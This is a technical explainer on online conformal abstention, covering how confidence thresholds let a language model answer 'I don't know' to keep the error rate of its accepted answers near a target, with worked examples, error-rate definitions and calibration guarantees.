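# Online conformal abstention: controlling the error rate of a language model's accepted answers in a stream of questions

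## Language models that may decline to answer

Online conformal abstention is a family of methods for limiting how often a language model gives its users wrong answers. A language model will usually produce a fluent answer to a factual question whether or not the answer is true, and researchers call the fluent false answers hallucinations. An abstention method gives each answer a confidence score and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the score falls below a threshold. "Online" means that the method keeps adjusting the threshold as questions come in. "Conformal" refers to conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that uses past data to provide error guarantees while assuming very little about where the data came from. The operator chooses a tolerable error rate, say 5%, and the method is designed to keep the share of wrong answers among the released ones near or below that rate.

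### The rule and two scores

G(x) denotes the model's answer to a question x, and f(x, G(x)) is the confidence score, which the system computes without knowing the correct answer. The system returns G(x) if f(x, G(x)) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses this rule with scores between 0 and 1. The rule doesn't require retraining the model. At τ = 0 the system answers every question, and raising τ can only turn answers into abstentions.

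The simplest score comes from the model's own token probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an answer ŷ of n tokens has a probability equal to the product of n numbers. Length-normalised token probability takes the n-th root of that product:

$$f_{\text{std}}(x,\hat y)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(\hat y_i\mid x,\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{i-1})\Big)^{1/n}$$

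Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. If every token has probability 0.95 in a 50-token answer and 0.8 in a 5-token answer, the raw products are about 0.08 and 0.33. The short answer would then score about four times higher, even though the model was less sure of each token. After taking roots, the scores are 0.95 and 0.8. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) avoids raw probabilities because the longer an answer is, the less its probability reveals about whether it is right. Even with normalisation, a model may spread its probability over several phrasings of the same correct fact and so look unsure of each.

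Self-consistency gets around the phrasing problem by comparing meanings. The system asks the model the same question several more times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks how many of the sampled answers entail the one it is about to release. (One text entails another if anybody who accepts the first must accept the second.) With k samples y′₁, …, y′ₖ and an entailment score f_E from a separate model, the formula is

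$$f_{\text{con}}(x,\hat y)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}f_E(y'_j,\hat y)$$

Lee and colleagues use five samples. Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch* and the candidate answer is "George Eliot". Three samples name George Eliot, one of which adds the year 1871, and the other two name Jane Austen and Charlotte Brontë. If the entailment model returns 1 for those three and 0 for the others, the score is 0.6. The sample with the date counts in full because it entails the shorter answer, even though the shorter answer doesn't entail it. At τ = 0.7, the system would withhold this answer even though it is correct.

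Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a variant in which the language model compares the samples. Each sample's score is the number of other samples that resemble it, and the system proposes the sample with the highest score. Comparing every pair of k samples takes on the order of k² extra calls to the model, so they also tried asking in a single call how many of the other samples match a given one. On a dataset with long responses, these scores led to far fewer abstentions than token probabilities did, while on short trivia answers the two kinds of score performed about equally. However, if the model repeats the same mistake in every sample, the wrong answer gets a perfect score.

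### Deciding whether an answer was right

To set a threshold sensibly, the system needs to find out whether at least some of its answers were correct, which for free text requires a separate checking procedure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses exact matching, which normalises the answer and looks for it in a list of accepted aliases. This takes little computation, but it marks a correct answer wrong whenever the list lacks that wording. Word overlap is less strict. For the short answers of TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measure what share of the reference answer's words appear in the model's answer. For longer answers, they ask a language model to rate the similarity of the two texts from 1 to 10 and count a rating above a cut-off as a match. Their matching function also needs the question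 as an input, because answers with different meanings can be equally correct, as "London" and "Paris" are when someone asks for any European capital.

Entailment can also be used here, by comparing the model's answer with the reference answer instead of with more samples from the model. Lee and colleagues give the question, the reference and the model's answer to a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and use its verdict as the feedback. Its verdicts agreed with human annotators on 91.69% of about 4,300 answers. Any guarantee based on these verdicts limits how many answers the judge marks wrong, which may differ from how many are actually wrong.

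### Four outcomes

The system's decision and the judge's verdict combine to give four cases. The table shows invented but plausible numbers for 100 questions. The model alone would get 20 of them wrong, a base error rate μ of 20%.

| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (the user sees the answer) | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Rejected (the user sees "I don't know") | 14 | 16 | 30 |
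| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The answer rate is 70%. Of the 70 answers that users see, 4 (5.7%) are wrong. The system also withholds 14 correct answers. Raising τ moves answers from the upper row to the lower without changing the column totals. With a perfect score, some threshold would withhold exactly the 20 wrong answers. With real scores, right and wrong answers occur at every level, so a stricter threshold usually withholds some correct answers too.

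An error rate can be very misleading without an answer rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* with two imaginary models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. As a share of all questions, the first model gives 0.05% wrong answers and 4.95% correct ones, and the second gives 8% wrong answers and 72% correct ones. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

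### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when a machine should abstain predates language models. Chow, who worked on character recognition, published it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose an error has a loss of 1, an abstention a loss of c, and a correct answer a loss of 0. If the probability of error is q, the expected loss is q for answering and c for abstaining, so the machine should answer when q < c. With c = 0.25, it should answer when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule, which also covers errors of unequal seriousness: the machine should abstain when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss from abstaining.

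The same rule applies to an exam that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and −L for a mistake. A student who is right with probability p expects to score p − (1 − p)L by answering, which is positive when p > L/(1 + L). This threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. In Chow's terms, c = 1/(1 + L).

Chow's rule needs the actual probability of error, which a confidence score rarely provides. The 0.6 in the *Middlemarch* example means that three of five samples agreed, and 60% of answers with that score need not be correct. Chow's rule also assumes that the operator specifies how bad an abstention is relative to a wrong answer, whereas the operator here specifies an error rate. The threshold τ that gives a 5% error rate depends on the model, the score and the questions, so it has to be found from data.

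### Questions in a stream

In the online setting, each round t runs as follows:

1. A question arrives. It may come from an ordinary user, or from an opponent who has watched every earlier round.
2. The model writes an answer, the system scores it and compares the score with the current threshold τ_t, and the user receives either the answer or "I don't know".
3. Some feedback may follow, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
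4. The method uses whatever it has learned to set τ_{t+1}.

The feedback in step 3 varies widely. Under full feedback, the system learns after every question whether the model's answer was right, even if it withheld that answer. Under accepted-only feedback, it learns this only for answers it released. This is more realistic, since a user who reads "I don't know" has no answer to rate. Opponents are also limited. In the protocol of Lee and colleagues, the system draws its threshold partly at random, and the opponent must choose the question and the reference answer without seeing that round's decision.

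The questions in a stream can become harder even when no adversary is choosing them. Lee and colleagues built one of their test streams from 15,000 TriviaQA questions followed by 15,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries that are harder for the models. A threshold that suits the first half can let through too many errors in the second.

### Why not just tell the model?

In 2026, several groups tested versions of the instruction "answer only if you are at least 90% sure", and models followed it only partially or not at all. If operators could rely on such a prompt, they would not need these methods.

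Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute guessing to how people grade models. Most benchmarks give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. They stated the scoring rule in the prompt and ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at the thresholds matching penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, worse than the zero a system would get by never answering.

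In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. Abstention barely changed with the penalty, even on a benchmark of expert questions that the models mostly got wrong. The researchers then applied the L/(1 + L) cut-off themselves, using the confidence that each model had reported in words. For penalties of 10 and above, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score on the expert questions, rescaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. Despite this large gain, the score was still worse than it would have been if the model had abstained on every question, because the reported confidence was far too high.

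However, there is evidence that language models' confidence affects whether they abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and told them to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold and tracked the models' confidence. The researchers also changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B from a low-confidence pattern to a high-confidence one, which cut abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%. But the models did not follow the thresholds accurately. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but according to the fitted curve it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. Gemma 3 hardly abstained under most thresholds until the researchers generated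 20 rewordings of the prompt and kept the one that worked best.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that the prompt's wording affected abstention more than the threshold stated in the prompt. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Moon then applied the threshold outside the model, to a score called P(True), which is the probability the model gives when asked whether its own answer is correct, rescaled to match labelled examples. The answer rate was then 46% at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9.

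Newer and larger models may well comply better. But even perfect compliance would not give the operator a guarantee, because the model would apply the threshold to its own estimate of its chance of being correct, and that estimate can be too high.

A model can also be trained to abstain. Zhang and colleagues found that its answer rate is then largely fixed, since retraining TruthRL, one such method, with different rewards for abstaining barely changed the rate. TruthRL made fewer errors than an outside threshold at the same answer rate, but mainly because training had improved its answers. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model got wrong, and an outside threshold on a good agreement-based score matched that figure.

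An external threshold can still fail when the questions change. Moon calibrated a system on TriviaQA and then tested it on PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and did worse than if it had never answered. Terven and colleagues had the same problem when they applied a filter from TriviaQA to a version of Natural Questions. These failures are the practical reason to let the threshold change.

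### From Chow to "conformal abstention"

Chow's rule assumes that the probability of error is known, but it is uncertain how a neural network's scores relate to that probability. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) therefore uses labelled examples to set a score threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted predictions below a level the user picks. This approach, usually called selective classification, assumes a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of labels, where checking correctness is trivial.

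In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied the idea to free-text answers, using tools from conformal prediction to set the threshold. Lee and colleagues credit them with the term "conformal abstention". Geifman and El-Yaniv control the number of wrong accepted answers divided by the number of accepted answers, whereas Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues control the same number divided by the number of all questions, including abstentions. In the table of 100 questions, the first rate is 5.7% and the second is 4%.

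## What counts as the error rate of accepted answers

A 5% error target can mean several things. The system in the table of 100 questions has a joint error rate (wrong accepted answers divided by all questions) of 4%, which meets the target. But its selective risk (wrong accepted answers divided by all accepted answers) is 5.7%, which misses it. Researchers use four other definitions, sometimes under the same name. The guarantees researchers give also differ in what they average over and how often they may fail.

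### Errors per question and per accepted answer

The answer rate connects selective risk to the joint error rate:

$$\text{selective risk}=\frac{\text{joint error rate}}{\text{answer rate}}$$

Suppose the joint error rate is 5% and the answer rate is 25%. Out of 1,000 questions, the system answers 250 and gets 50 of them wrong, so 20% of accepted answers are wrong. If it answered only 100 questions at the same joint error rate, half of its answers would be wrong.

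Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues control the joint error rate, which they call the "hallucination risk". Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object that anyone can see whether the model has answered, so it is more useful to know the chance that an answer is correct given that there is one. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, see a use for both. The joint error rate suits an operator who can tolerate a fixed amount of harm, because if the rate is at most α, the expected number of wrong answers in m questions is at most αm, however many the system answers. A help desk that can correct only 50 mistakes per 1,000 questions needs this kind of limit. But a user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the selective risk.

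The joint error rate is also easier to control. Raising the threshold τ never adds wrong accepted answers, so the joint error rate never goes up. But a higher threshold can raise selective risk by removing correct answers. If the system accepts ten answers, one of which is wrong, and a higher threshold removes four of the correct ones, selective risk rises from 10% to about 17%.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, therefore work with an excess that avoids the division:

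$$\text{excess}=\text{wrong accepted answers}-\alpha\times\text{accepted answers}$$

Selective risk is at most α exactly when the excess is zero or less. Each wrong accepted answer adds 1 − α to the excess and each correct one subtracts α, so at a target of 5% it takes 19 correct answers to offset one mistake. In the table of 100 questions, the excess is 4 − 0.05 × 70 = 0.5, just over the limit of zero. The same excess puts selective risk further above target when the system answers fewer questions. If the excess averages 0.01 per question, selective risk is one percentage point above target for a system that answers everything, but four points above target for one that answers 25% of questions.

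When a system accepts no answers, its selective risk is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Lee and colleagues set it to the target α, while *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) sets it to 0. Under either convention, a system that never answers meets every target.

### The selection effect

Conformal prediction usually produces a set of possible labels, built so that such sets miss the true label at most, say, 10% of the time. An operator could turn this into an abstention rule by answering when the set has a single member and otherwise saying "I don't know". The answers given under this rule can be wrong far more than 10% of the time, because the 10% limit applies to all the sets together.

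Humbert and colleagues demonstrate this with points in the plane drawn from two equally common classes. Each class has a normal distribution with variance 1 in both directions, one centred at (0, 0) and the other at (1, 1). The classes overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would get about 24% of the points wrong. The researchers ran an existing online conformal method with a target of 10%, and well above 10% of the sets with one label were wrong.

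In this set-up, a classifier that knows the exact class probabilities and whose sets miss the true label 10% of the time should return one label in about 65% of cases and both labels in the other 35%. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so every miss is a single-label set, and about 15% of single-label sets are wrong. To lower that to 10%, the classifier would have to return a single label in only about 42% of cases, and its sets would then miss the true label about 4% of the time overall.

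The 10% is a joint error rate, since it counts errors against all cases. As before, dividing it by the answer rate, here 65%, gives the selective risk, about 15%. With more than two labels this division is not exact, because a set with several labels can also miss the true one.

Selection can cause the same problem even when it doesn't depend on the size of the set. Humbert and colleagues took a series of electricity prices and kept only the predictions made after the previous price had fallen below a cut-off. The existing method's miss rate on the selected cases was again far above its target. Their algorithm, OnlineSCI, updates its threshold only on selected cases, and its miss rate stayed close to the target in both examples.

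### The false discovery rate and its marginal version

Lee and colleagues define selective risk as the share of accepted answers that are wrong in a particular stream, and note that for right-or-wrong feedback this is "the false discovery rate". In statistics, the term usually means the expected value of that share. It comes from testing many hypotheses at once, where a discovery is a rejected hypothesis and a false discovery is a wrongly rejected one. Here each accepted answer counts as a discovery. Bai and Jin generalise the rate to errors of varying seriousness and call it the selective deployment risk.

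Wang and colleagues use the marginal version, which takes the two averages before dividing:

$$\text{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{wrong accepted}}{\max(1,\text{accepted})}\right],\qquad \text{marginal FDR}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong accepted}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{accepted}]}$$

The false discovery rate and its marginal version can differ greatly. For example, suppose a system receives questions in batches. It accepts nothing in nine batches out of ten, and in the tenth it accepts a single answer, which is always wrong. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is 0% in nine batches and 100% in one, so the false discovery rate, which averages these shares, is 10%. The marginal version divides the average number of wrong accepted answers per batch by the average number of accepted answers, which gives 0.1 / 0.1 = 100%. This describes the system better, because every answer it accepts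 is wrong.

The false discovery rate can also be higher than the marginal rate. Suppose that on half of all days a system accepts 100 answers with 2 mistakes, and on the other half it accepts 10 answers with 2 mistakes. The daily shares are 2% and 20%, so the false discovery rate is 11%, but only 4 of every 110 accepted answers are wrong, a marginal rate of 3.6%. The rates differ because the false discovery rate weights every day equally, while the marginal rate weights every accepted answer equally. As Bai and Jin point out, the false discovery rate for a very large batch is close to the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, so the distinction matters most when the system accepts few answers at a time.

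### Bad months and bad topics

All of these rates are averages, and an acceptable average can include a long period with a high error rate. Suppose a system releases 1,000 answers a month. For eleven months 4% of them are wrong, and in the twelfth month, after the questions change, 16% are wrong. That makes 440 + 160 = 600 wrong answers out of 12,000, or 5% for the year. The system meets an annual target of 5%, even though its error rate in the last month was four times the rate in earlier months.

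Humbert and colleagues define the instantaneous error rate to expose this kind of failure. It is the probability that the answer in round t is wrong, given that the system accepts it and given everything that happened in earlier rounds:

$$\text{IER}_t=P(\text{answer }t\text{ is wrong}\mid\text{answer }t\text{ is accepted, all earlier rounds})$$

In the example, this would be about 4% for most of the year and about 16% in the last month. An operator can't get it directly from the record, because each answer is either right or wrong. Humbert and colleagues could calculate it in their simulations because they had chosen the data distribution.

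Errors can also cluster by topic. The overall selective risk is the average of the selective risks in each group of questions, weighted by the group's share of accepted answers. If 900 accepted answers on general topics include 27 mistakes (3%) and 100 on medicine include 23 (23%), the overall rate is again 5%. An operator who checks only the overall rate would miss the high error rate in medicine.

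Gaps this large do occur. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model that answered every question got 43.9% wrong in English and 57.0% wrong in Arabic. When it answered only the 20% of questions in each language that it was most confident about, its error rates fell to 9.8% and 35.4%, but the gap between the languages widened from 13 percentage points to nearly 26. The two benchmarks contain different questions, so language may not account for the whole gap.

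A high error rate in one group also makes the overall rate sensitive to the mix of accepted answers. If medicine grows from 10% to 30% of the accepted answers in the example above, overall selective risk rises from 5% to 9%, even though the error rate within each subject stays the same. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using multiple-choice science questions and a target error rate of 10%. They chose a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then applied it to a mixture in which half the questions were hard. Over 500 random splits of the data, the overall error rate of accepted answers exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, it did not exceed 10% in any trial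 for either model.

This test was partly circular, because the researchers had sorted the questions by the same confidence score that the threshold used. When they sorted them by another model's score, the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. However, protecting every group can mean answering far fewer questions. On questions with an unchanged mixture, the full method of Salem and colleagues, which aims to keep every group within the limit at once, cut Qwen3-4B's answer rate from 85% to 48%.

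### What a guarantee promises

Each of these quantities can come with a stronger or weaker guarantee. The weakest common guarantee holds in expectation. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues choose a threshold from a calibration set and prove that the joint error rate is at most α on average over both the calibration set and the next question. If half of all possible calibration sets led to a joint error rate of 2% and the other half to 8%, the average would be 5%, and the guarantee would hold for α = 5%. But an operator normally has only one calibration set, so their threshold could have a joint error rate of 8%.

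The marginal false discovery rate averages over calibration sets, but it gives more weight to thresholds that accept more answers. Suppose two calibration sets are equally likely. With the threshold from the first, the model answers 80% of questions, and 4% of those answers are wrong. With the threshold from the second, it answers 10% of questions, and 13% of those answers are wrong. The marginal rate is (0.032 + 0.013) / (0.80 + 0.10) = 5%, but an operator who draws the second set gets few answers and an error rate of 13%.

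A stronger guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the threshold in use has an error rate of at most α. With δ = 10%, at most one calibration set in ten leads to a threshold with an error rate above α. A guarantee in expectation implies only a very weak version of this. By Markov's inequality, if the average error rate is 5%, the chance of getting a threshold with an error rate of 50% or more is at most 10%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also use methods that leave a wider safety margin. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) draws the same distinction between existing methods and adds a method whose guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it relies on a large calibration set.

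Wang and colleagues split their labelled data in two and use the second part to set the final threshold. With probability 1 − δ over the first part, their procedure meets the target error rate on average over the second part, so the threshold in use may still be too lenient. They compare this with Learn then Test, an older method whose 1 − δ does apply to the threshold in use. Despite its stronger guarantee, Learn then Test had the higher answer rate in 51 of 60 comparisons. On one set of common-sense questions with a target of 20%, the model's base error rate was only 16%, so it didn't need to abstain at all. Learn then Test answered 99.9% of these questions with 16.0% wrong, while the new method answered 77.5% with 7.8% wrong.

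Even this stronger guarantee applies to the threshold's underlying error rate, so the next batch of answers can have a higher error rate by chance. If each accepted answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, more than 5 of the next 100 will be wrong about 38% of the time.

Both kinds of guarantee assume that future questions resemble the calibration set. Some online methods drop this assumption and limit the realised selective risk for every possible sequence of questions, including one that an opponent has chosen. The limit is the target α plus a remainder that shrinks as accepted answers accumulate. The remainder is necessary because an opponent can begin with a question that the model gets wrong, and if the system accepts that answer, selective risk starts at 100%.

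Lee and colleagues aim for an excess that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, roughly in proportion to √T. Suppose the excess after 10,000 questions is 100 wrong answers. Selective risk would be one percentage point above the target if the system accepted every answer, but ten points above if it accepted only 1,000. A system that seldom answers therefore needs a much longer stream before such a guarantee puts a useful limit on selective risk. So does a system that runs a separate copy of the method for each topic, because the possible gap above the target for each topic shrinks only as that topic's own accepted answers accumulate.

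No method can guarantee a limit on the instantaneous error rate for every stream of questions, because an opponent who knows the model's weaknesses can make the next answer almost certainly wrong. Humbert and colleagues prove that this rate approaches α, but only under further assumptions, such as independent questions from an unchanging source. Their bound on realised selective risk doesn't need these assumptions.

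The last kind of guarantee covers all times. A statement that holds with 95% probability on any one date may well fail on some date. If an operator checks a fresh set of answers every week, and each weekly statement has an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false statement in a year is 93%. A guarantee for all times keeps the probability that it ever fails at or below δ, so the operator can check the results at any time and decide whether to stop based on them. Humbert and colleagues' bound on realised selective risk holds at every round with no failure probability, although the remainder can be large early on. Lee and colleagues' bound applies at the end of a stream whose length the operator sets in advance.

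Groups raise the same problem as dates. Salem and colleagues divide δ by the number of groups. With five groups and δ = 5%, each group's guarantee fails with a probability of at most 1%, so the probability that any of the five fails is at most 5%.

The table shows which guarantees each work gives. "Follows" means that limiting selective risk for every sequence also limits the quantity in that row, and a dash means that none of these works gives the guarantee.

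| Quantity | In expectation | With probability 1 − δ over past data | For every sequence, plus a shrinking remainder | At all times at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate | Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Follows | Follows |
| Selective risk | See the two false discovery rates | Learn then Test | Humbert and colleagues; Lee and colleagues | Humbert and colleagues, with the remainder |
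| False discovery rate | Bai and Jin | Already an average | Follows | Follows |
| Marginal false discovery rate | Wang and colleagues, if a safe starting threshold is known | Wang and colleagues, over the first part of the data only | Follows | Follows |
| Instantaneous error rate | – | Humbert and colleagues, approximately, after many rounds from an unchanging source | Impossible | – |
| Selective risk within a group | – | Salem and colleagues, for all groups at once | By running a separate copy for each group | By running a separate copy for each group |

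## Calibrating on a fixed set of questions, and why a stream breaks the guarantee

The simplest method is to set the threshold τ once. The operator collects questions with known answers, runs the model on them, picks τ and keeps it fixed. This provides a guarantee, but only if later questions and the system's use of them meet several conditions that a stream tends to violate.

### The rank argument

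The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from an unchanging source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. A series with a trend is not exchangeable.

Split conformal prediction uses exchangeability to build prediction sets. For each of n calibration questions, the operator records the confidence score that the model gives to the correct label. Let q be the k-th lowest of these scores, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The prediction set for a new question contains every label that scores at least q, so it misses the correct label only if that label's score is among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores. Under exchangeability the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so (ignoring ties)

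$$P(\text{miss})=\frac{k}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

With 99 calibration questions and α = 5%, k is 5, and the new score is among the lowest five of 100 with probability exactly 5%. This holds even if the model is poor and its scores are inaccurate. However, the method needs at least 19 calibration questions at this α, because with fewer, k is zero and the set has to contain every label.

### Conformal risk control

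An abstaining system needs to limit a different event, namely that an answer is wrong and the system accepts it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues do this with conformal risk control, a generalisation of the rank argument by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. Let W(τ) be the number of wrong accepted answers in the calibration set at threshold τ. For right-or-wrong answers, the rule is to use the lowest τ for which

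$$\frac{W(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

With 999 calibration questions and α = 5%, this allows 49 wrong accepted answers. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the operator already knew whether the model's next answer was right. They could pool all n + 1 questions and find the lowest threshold, τ*, at which at most α(n + 1) of them have wrong accepted answers.
2. τ* depends only on which questions are in the pool. Under exchangeability, the next question is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that its answer is wrong and accepted at τ* is at most α.
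3. In reality the operator doesn't know whether the next answer is right, so the rule assumes the worst and counts it as another wrong accepted answer. This is the "+1". The threshold that the rule picks is therefore at least τ*.
4. Raising a threshold never adds wrong accepted answers, so the joint error rate at the chosen threshold is also at most α.

The safety margin is only about 1/n. With 800 calibration questions and a target of 10%, the rule allows 79 wrong accepted answers. A standard 95% confidence bound (Hoeffding's inequality) would allow only 45 because its margin is proportional to 1/√n. In return, the stricter bound, unlike conformal risk control, protects an operator against an unlucky calibration set.

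### The 2024 experiments

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested this with Gemini Pro on 1,000 TriviaQA questions and 4,000 questions from Temporal Sequences, a dataset of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. They held out 20% of each dataset for testing. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled ten more. They used three scores. The first, the match count, is the number of samples that the model rated as agreeing with the answer. The second, the expected match count, is the average of the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The third is the answer's log-probability.

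The table shows their results for the largest calibration sets, 3,200 and 800 questions. The last column is the joint error rate divided by the answer rate.

| Dataset and target | Score | Joint error rate | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 59.5% | 2.5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 3.5% | 66.9% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 3.8% | 38.6% | 9.8% |
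| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 0% | – |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 7.1% | 34.7% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 6.2% | 45.6% | 14% |

Every joint error rate is below its target, but on TriviaQA about a fifth of the answers accepted using the expected match count were wrong. A user who had heard of a "10% hallucination rate" would probably expect fewer errors.

The match count failed on TriviaQA because it can only be a whole number from 0 to 10. Even when the system required all ten samples to agree, it accepted too many wrong answers, and the only stricter option was to answer nothing. The expected match count can take fractional values, so it allows thresholds between these two settings.

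The "+1" matters most for small calibration sets. With 20 TriviaQA questions and a target of 10%, conformal risk control allows one wrong accepted answer, and its average joint error rates were 6.4% with the expected match count and 4.3% with log-probability. Without the "+1", the operator would allow two wrong accepted answers, and the averages were 12.5% and 14.0%, above the target.

### Why selective risk is harder

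The last step of the proof above fails for selective risk, because a higher threshold can raise selective risk. For the same reason, the method of Geifman and El-Yaniv can fail. It searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range, which makes sense only if the risk moves in one direction as the threshold rises. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that the search may therefore miss every valid threshold.

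The denominator of the error rate is also random, because an operator with 1,000 calibration questions doesn't know in advance how many answers a threshold will accept. The evidence is much weaker if it accepts 30 than if it accepts 600. Strict thresholds look the safest, but they accept the fewest answers, so their error rates are estimated from the least data.

### An exact bound on the error rate

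One solution is to treat the accepted answers as a sample in their own right. Fix a threshold, and suppose it accepts m calibration answers, w of them wrong. If the questions are independent draws from one source, then, given m, the number of errors has a binomial distribution with m trials and an error probability R, the true selective risk. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, published in 1934, is the largest R that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors:

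$$R_{\text{upper}}=\sup\{R:\;P(\text{Binomial}(m,R)\le w)\ge\delta\}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true selective risk is no higher than this bound.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 calibration questions, wants a selective risk of at most 5%, and considers four thresholds. The last two columns give the bound for δ = 5% and δ = 1.25%.

| τ | Accepted | Wrong | Share wrong | 95% bound | 98.75% bound |
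|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| 0.7 | 420 | 15 | 3.6% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

At τ = 0.8, a true selective risk of 4.8% would give a 5% chance of eight or fewer errors in 300 answers. A ninth error would raise the bound from 4.8% to 5.2%, and the threshold would fail. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound of 9.7% for the same eight errors.

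Each 95% bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so an operator who searches all four for one below the target has more chances to choose a threshold whose bound is wrong. The threshold τ = 0.6 has the highest answer rate and a bound below the target, but that isn't enough to justify picking it.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing the thresholds in order, from strict to lenient, and stopping at the first failure. In the example, it would accept 0.9 and 0.8, stop at 0.7 and use 0.8. This needs no further correction as long as the operator fixes the thresholds and their order before looking at the data, because only the bound for the first threshold whose true selective risk is above α has to be right. The procedure can't accept that threshold or a later one unless that bound is too low, which happens with probability at most δ.

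Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove a guarantee for CIC, a method that divides δ among the K thresholds instead. With K = 4, that means using the 98.75% column, where only τ = 0.9 passes, so the system would answer 20% of questions instead of 30%. However, their theorem doesn't cover the algorithm they print, which tries every calibration score as a threshold and keeps the most lenient one that passes at the full δ. In the example, that threshold would be 0.6.

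As written, the COIN rule would also fail in practice, because it requires every stricter threshold to pass too, and the strictest ones accept too few answers. If a threshold accepts m answers and all of them are right, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 − δ^{1/m}, which is 95% for a single answer and δ = 5%. The operator therefore has to start at a preset threshold that accepts more answers. For a 5% target and the same δ, it must accept at least 59, even if none are wrong.

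The same formula casts doubt on some of the results Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reported in 2024. With ten calibration questions and no errors, the bound is 26%, so no method can guarantee a 10% error rate with 95% confidence. Yet they report that with ten calibration questions and that target, one of their high-probability methods answered 99.6% of the Temporal Sequences questions and got 12.3% wrong. With a correct bound, the system would have withheld every answer, so their figures for this method with small calibration sets can't be right.

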